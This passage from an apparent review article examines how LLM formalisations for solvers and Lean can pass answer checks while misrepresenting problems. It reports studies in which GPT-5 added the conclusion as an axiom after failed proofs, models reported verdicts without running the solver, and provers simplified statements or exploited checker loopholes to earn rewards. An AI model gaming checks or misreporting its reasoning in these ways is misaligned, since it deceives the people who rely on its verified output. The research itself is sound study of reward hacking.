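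The two rates also measure different ways that a wrong formalisation can give the right answer. The four optimisation programs passed because their errors did not affect the optimum. The contradictory formalisations passed because the contradiction alone was enough to prove the verdict, which happened to be right. A full pass rate for three-label questions would also have to include errors that don't change the answer, and the 69 cases contain no information about those.

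A fairer comparison would hold the formalisations fixed and change only the query. Researchers could take the 321 unfaithful optimisation programs and check whether each one's best cost is below some threshold. Many programs with the wrong cost would still give the right yes-or-no answer, and the difference in pass rate between the two queries would be due to the query alone.

### Five-option puzzles

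No comparable audit of right answers appears to exist for puzzles with five options, although one such benchmark, the law-school test AR-LSAT, is among the most widely used tests of solver-based reasoning. Ni and colleagues, like others, use executable accuracy to detect failures of meaning, so they can't detect a wrong formalisation that happens to give the right answer.

The precision that Raza and Milic-Frayling report for AR-LSAT also measures the correctness of answers. Their PrOntoQA results allow a rough estimate for two-label questions. If the failed verifications there resemble the sample they read, about a quarter of all right answers came with a wrong formalisation. That sample was not limited to PrOntoQA or to right answers, so the estimate could be far off.

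*Sequent-Prover*, whose 37 benchmarks include AR-LSAT, sorts right answers by the quality of their formal support. It labels an attempt "Gold" if the answer is right and at least one solver call ran, was not trivial, used the problem's content and passed a test for detectable vacuity. Right answers with weaker support are labelled "Silver". These automatic tests check the program's structure, so a program that omits one of six seating rules could pass them all.

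The expert audit in *HyperLogic* covered formalisations whose answers agreed. But it took place before there was an answer key, so some of those answers may have been wrong.

The gap between correct answers and faithful formalisations matters more as models improve. The largest model that *Sequent-Prover* starts from answers correctly in 99.1% of attempts across the paper's 37 benchmarks, before any further training. An error analysis limited to wrong answers would cover less than 1% of those attempts and miss any unfaithful formalisations behind the correct answers.

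## Whether scoring by answers encourages wrong formalisations

The three views also differ on what happens when a system acts on the result of a check. If accidental passes are rare and random, a system can safely keep any formalisation that gives the expected answer. But if selecting for a matching answer or a finished proof makes accidental passes more common, the check becomes less reliable the more a system depends on it. A system can act on a result by choosing among candidate formalisations, retrying after an error, or training a model on the outcome, and the evidence differs for each.

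### Choosing among candidates

Choosing formalisations by their answers normally removes more unfaithful ones than faithful ones. In the earlier example with two possible answers, it lowers the unfaithful share from 30% to 18%. The share rises only if faithful formalisations pass less often than unfaithful ones.

Scoring by answers can encourage wrong formalisations when the expected answer depends on something the text does not state. *Know Your Limits* examines this problem in ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs clauses from real non-disclosure agreements with statements labelled Entailment, Contradiction or Neutral. The original labels follow ordinary legal interpretation. The researchers relabelled a sample by strict entailment and changed 109 labels, 89 of them to Neutral.

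In one example, a clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement to be checked is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause does not establish. If the expected label is Entailment, a faithful formalisation fails because it returns Neutral, while one that adds an axiom that the agreement states this purpose passes.

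The researchers scored their models against the strict labels, so they did not measure how many points such axioms would gain under the original labels. Strict labels reverse the incentive, because the extra axiom turns a correct Neutral into a wrong Entailment. But strict labels are hard to assign. Two annotators agreed on 81% of them, and most of their disagreements were between Entailment and Neutral.

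A developer who compares systems only by accuracy could even choose one that ignores its own formulas. The researchers asked five models to classify each statement by running a solver on the formulas they had written. The models often reported Entailment or Contradiction without running anything, in cases where Z3 returned Neutral. All five models' verdicts were still more accurate than Z3's, by 5 to 21 points. Code that never ran explains part of the gap for most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such code left after repairs, but its own verdicts were still 83.0% accurate, compared with 74.5% for Z3's.

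When there is no expected answer, a system can take a vote among its candidates. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, used a vote to produce the expected answers for their training problems. A language model formalises each optimisation problem in ten different roles, and the optimal value from the winning program becomes the expected answer. A vote on the value alone fails when many wrong programs agree, so their score also counts agreement on the structure of the program:

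```
score = √(same optimal value) + √(same direction)
      + √(same number of yes-or-no variables)
      + √(same number of other whole-number variables)
```

Each term counts the candidates that share that feature, and "direction" means whether the program maximises or minimises. With five candidates from a 7-billion-parameter model, the structural terms raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 42.2% to 45.0%. On the hardest benchmark, OptMATH, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 13.0%. The structure therefore contains information that the value lacks, although these figures still measure only whether the value is right. The method can also vote down a faithful program, since faithful programs may differ in their number of variables. If a shared misreading wins the vote, its value becomes the expected answer, and the check will then reject any faithful translation whose value differs.

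### Retrying until something passes

Retrying can make accidental passes more common even if later attempts at a problem are as good as the first. Suppose a model translates half of its problems faithfully in 90% of attempts and the other half in 10%, and that 30% of unfaithful translations pass.

| | One attempt | Retrying until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a passing formalisation | 65% | 100% |
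| Share of those that are faithful | 77% | 62% |

The retries mostly add hard problems, and most passes on those are accidental. Error messages may make this worse if the model changes the meaning of its translation to get rid of the error.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models asked for a proof engage in *formalisation gaming*, which they define as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof possible where a faithful one would not. The definition depends on the outcome, not on what the model intended. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step questions with yes-or-no answers. The models wrote their formalisations and proofs in Lean and could revise them after compiler errors. Kim and colleagues ran every condition three times.

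In the one-pass design, the model writes the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. There were three versions of the task:

| Version | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | find the answer and prove it, or answer Uncertain |
| Directed | prove a given answer, or report failure |
| Nudged | the same, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough and no example of reporting failure |

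For the last two versions, the model was asked to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If both proofs succeed, either a translation is unfaithful or the premises contradict one another.

The models usually reported failure when asked to prove the wrong answer. They proved both the right and the wrong answer on 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and version. Most of these problems were faulty in the dataset itself. In one story, James works in the lab according to one premise and doesn't according to the next, so any conclusion follows even from a faithful translation. Without the faulty problems, 0 to 4 remained. On Multi-LogiEval, the models proved both answers on 3 to 11 problems, partly because some questions could be read in two ways.

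Kim and colleagues also had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 judge 124 one-pass proofs of wrong answers, and it classified 95 of the formalisations (77%) as faithful. The hint seems to have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 judged formalisations in the nudged version were unfaithful (35%), compared with 12 of 75 in the other two versions (16%). Kim and colleagues conclude there was no systematic gaming in the one-pass design.

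That conclusion rests mostly on wrong answers, but an accidental pass is a wrong formalisation that gives the right answer. The paper describes a sample of correct predictions meant to reveal unfaithful formalisations, but reports no result. Its evaluation appendix reports only a manual check of 50 flagged cases, in which the judge had missed six errors.

The test in both directions does offer some evidence about right answers. Where both proofs succeeded, one of them usually proved the expected answer. According to the paper's text, all of these formalisations were faithful, but its case-by-case list marks 15 of the 79 (19%) as unfaithful, on five Multi-LogiEval problems. These problems are unusual because each also had a proof of the wrong answer, so 19% is probably too high for right answers in general. The list still shows that the one-pass design produced accidental passes.

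The two-stage design separates translation from proof. In the first stage, the model writes the axioms and the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it receives this code and the original text, and must replace the placeholder without changing anything else. GPT-5 broke that rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The judge classified 105 of these, leaving out two from faulty problems:

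| What GPT-5 added | Runs |
|---|---|
| the conclusion itself | 59 |
| common knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| an invented fact | 13 |
| something that contradicts the premises | 12 |
| another error | 2 |
| nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts. On problems where it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in the rest. This fits the idea that retrying encourages wrong formalisations. But the design also pushed GPT-5 strongly towards producing a proof. The first stage fixed the theorem before anyone knew whether it followed from the premises, so some theorems had no legitimate proof. GPT-5 was allowed to answer Uncertain, but the only example in its instructions ended in a successful proof.

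Checking the answer catches some of these proofs. Among problems whose expected answer was Uncertain, GPT-5 wrongly gave a definite answer 90 times in the two-stage design and 13 times in the one-pass baseline. Comparing the code from the two stages is a better test, because it reveals every added axiom, whether or not the answer is correct.

That comparison cannot detect mistakes made in the first stage, where DeepSeek-R1's errors were. The model changed its axioms in the second stage only twice. In one FOLIO problem, the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The expected answer is True, but a proof needs an unstated rule that connects winning at a place with winning at the event held there.

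DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, making it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial." The proof succeeded, the answer was right, and the judge did not flag the mistranslation. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully and could not prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered Uncertain, acknowledging that the axiom was not legitimate. An answer check accepts DeepSeek-R1's result and rejects GPT-5's, although only GPT-5 translated the premise correctly. As with the contract clause, the expected answer relies on something unstated, so a faithful translation does not lead to it.

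### Turning false claims into true ones

To find mistakes, some systems formalise claims that may be false, such as a student's proof or a language model's reasoning. *FaithformBench* uses the term *silent correction* for a translation that turns an invalid claim into a true formula. The opposite failure, *error induction*, turns a valid claim into a false formula.

To measure both, the researchers took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. A language model then made a small change to each step, intended to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each translation. Proving the translation of an altered step exposes a silent correction, and refuting the translation of an original step exposes an error induction. The method needs no reference formalisations, but it finds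 only some unfaithful translations, partly because the prover may fail. A translator could also get a perfect score by writing "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one.

Four of the systems were small models fine-tuned for translation into Lean, and four were general-purpose models. Among the fine-tuned models, Goedel induced the fewest errors but silently corrected the most steps. The general-purpose models silently corrected fewer steps, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had fewer detected failures overall than Goedel on all four datasets.

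A translation can also depend on whether the claim is true. In the earlier example with 3ˣ = 5, the fine-tuned model Kimina correctly made x a real number when translating the original step, but wrongly made it a natural number when translating the altered step.

The researchers suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. That is plausible, because on true theorems a translator loses nothing by favouring formulas that a prover can prove. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of training, since the general-purpose models are also much larger. Goedel's rate may also be high partly because it produced invalid Lean less often than the other fine-tuned models, which gave it more chances to write a provable statement. The general-purpose models show that a translator can write valid Lean without correcting so many errors.

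The researchers repeated the test on the fine-tuned models, using fixed rules instead of a language model to alter the steps. On the three harder datasets, the share of altered steps for which Goedel's translation was provable rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points. They think this is because the cruder errors were easier to detect and correct. The rules also sometimes leave a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", which would also raise the share.

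*LeanSide* found the same asymmetry with real students, and over half of the unfaithful translations of incorrect steps came from retrying after compiler errors. The component that retried writes only statements and leaves the proofs to another component, so it retried only until Lean accepted a statement as well formed. That is a much weaker requirement than a proof, but retrying to meet it still changed the meaning.

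Silent correction does the most damage in a checker because it hides the mistakes the checker is meant to find. *LeanSide* translated 3.5% of all steps unfaithfully, but 19% of incorrect steps. If the altered version of a step is true, the checker approves the student's mistake.

*LeanSide* reduces the risk by translating its Lean statements back into ordinary language for the student. In a study with 23 participants, the students' judgements matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. The student who wrote a step is well placed to notice a change in its meaning, but a system that checks a language model's reasoning has no such reader unless someone adds one.

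### Training on the solver's verdict

The problem of rewarding right answers with wrong reasoning predates solver-based training. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compares ways of training models to grade mathematical solutions, notes that grading by the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

Reinforcement learning for optimisation problems has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues reward a program for using the right format, running, and producing the expected optimal value. Later in training, a correct answer earns a bonus if the program uses advanced modelling techniques. None of these rewards tests whether each constraint matches the text. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) likewise gives credit for correctness only when the solver's result matches the expected one.

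This kind of training improves accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.1% on five benchmarks, slightly more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Their main results include only accuracy, so they don't show how many of the rewarded programs misrepresented their problems.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives limited evidence of the problem. They normally penalise the model for changing its formulas and code too much during training. Without that penalty, the execution rate on OptMATH fell from 88.1% to 72.5%. They explain that the model can then add irrelevant constraints from a question's background. The execution rate falls only when programs fail to return a valid result. A program with an irrelevant constraint that left the optimum unchanged would not have lowered the rate, and it would have earned the full reward.

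*Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) points out that a single reward for the whole response gives every word the same credit, so the reward cannot show which modelling choice was responsible for the result. If a program omits a constraint and still reaches the right value, training reinforces the omission along with everything else. The paper describes StepORLM, an earlier method, as one attempt to solve this by giving feedback on the intermediate modelling steps.

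The share of rewards that goes to unfaithful formalisations depends on how often they pass. In the audit of DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 1% of unfaithful optimisation programs passed. At that rate, a model that translates only 30% of problems faithfully would get between 2% and 3% of its rewards from unfaithful programs. If the answers were True or False and unfaithful formalisations passed half the time, that share would be 54%.

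Training on these rewards might make unfaithful formalisations more common. Suppose that half of a model's attempts at a problem are faithful and pass, a tenth are unfaithful but pass, and the rest fail. If training makes all passing attempts more likely in the same proportion until none fail, faithful attempts will rise from 50% to 83% of the total and unfaithful ones from 10% to 17%. The unfaithful attempts' share of the rewards will stay at one in six, because both kinds earn the same reward and training therefore does nothing to replace one with the other.

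In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of misplaced rewards in a related area, training models to write Python programs. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, with five repetitions of 400 steps each. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. An attempt counts as a false positive if it passes the original tests but fails the larger set.

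Zhang reports that 8.82% of the rewarded attempts were false positives. An audit of all 2,821 found that 47.57% contained programs that were actually wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In most of the others, the fault was in the extra tests or a time limit, or the program followed a different but acceptable convention. Counting disagreements between the two sets of tests would therefore have overstated the problem about twofold.

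The false positives did not become more common among rewarded attempts as training went on. By the average Zhang used to track them, their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. On most of the tasks Zhang examined for this, the untrained models' passing programs already included the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the evidence fits selection rather than learning, meaning that the weak tests let through mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. On tasks outside the training set, the copy trained on the larger set of tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

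These results agree with the simple model, in which the unfaithful share of rewarded attempts stays constant. Part of the study should carry over to formalisations, because a query accepts the same wrong formalisation every time, just as a weak test accepts the same wrong program. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often passing programs failed the extra tests. This failure rate predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Researchers could sample formalisations in the same way and remove or strengthen the queries that accept unfaithful ones.

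The reassuring result applies less well to formalisers. The models were small and the training was short, although a longer run of 800 steps also showed no growth. More importantly, the wrong programs were specific to their tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so there was no general trick to learn. However, formalisers can use tricks that work on many problems, since they can prove any conclusion by adding it as an axiom or by making the premises contradictory.

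Training provers to produce finished proofs has led to tricks of this kind. *GAR* (2025) describes training a prover that could change the formal statements it was supposed to prove. Without a penalty for changing them, the prover simplified statements more and more often, and by the fourth step it had altered 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40%. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a prover's success rate rose suddenly during training because the prover exploited loopholes in the checker, and that fixing the reward suppressed the cheating.

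Checking against an expected answer gives some protection against such tricks, because adding the conclusion as an axiom earns a reward only when the expected answer is True. Rewarding any finished proof lacks this protection. The risk therefore seems greatest when the reward depends only on a proof, smaller with True-or-False labels, and smallest when the solver must produce a particular number. No study cited here has tested this ordering directly, which would require auditing the same model's passing formalisations before and after training with each kind of reward.

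Adding a test of meaning to the reward can help. *FormaRL* (2025) trains a formaliser with a reward that combines a syntax check with a language model's judgement of whether the translation is consistent with the text. Removing either part led to severe exploitation of the reward. When both parts were used, the researchers found no evidence of exploitation in 100 samples they reviewed by hand. But formalisers trained with a weaker judge produced code that passed the syntax check more often and preserved the meaning less well.
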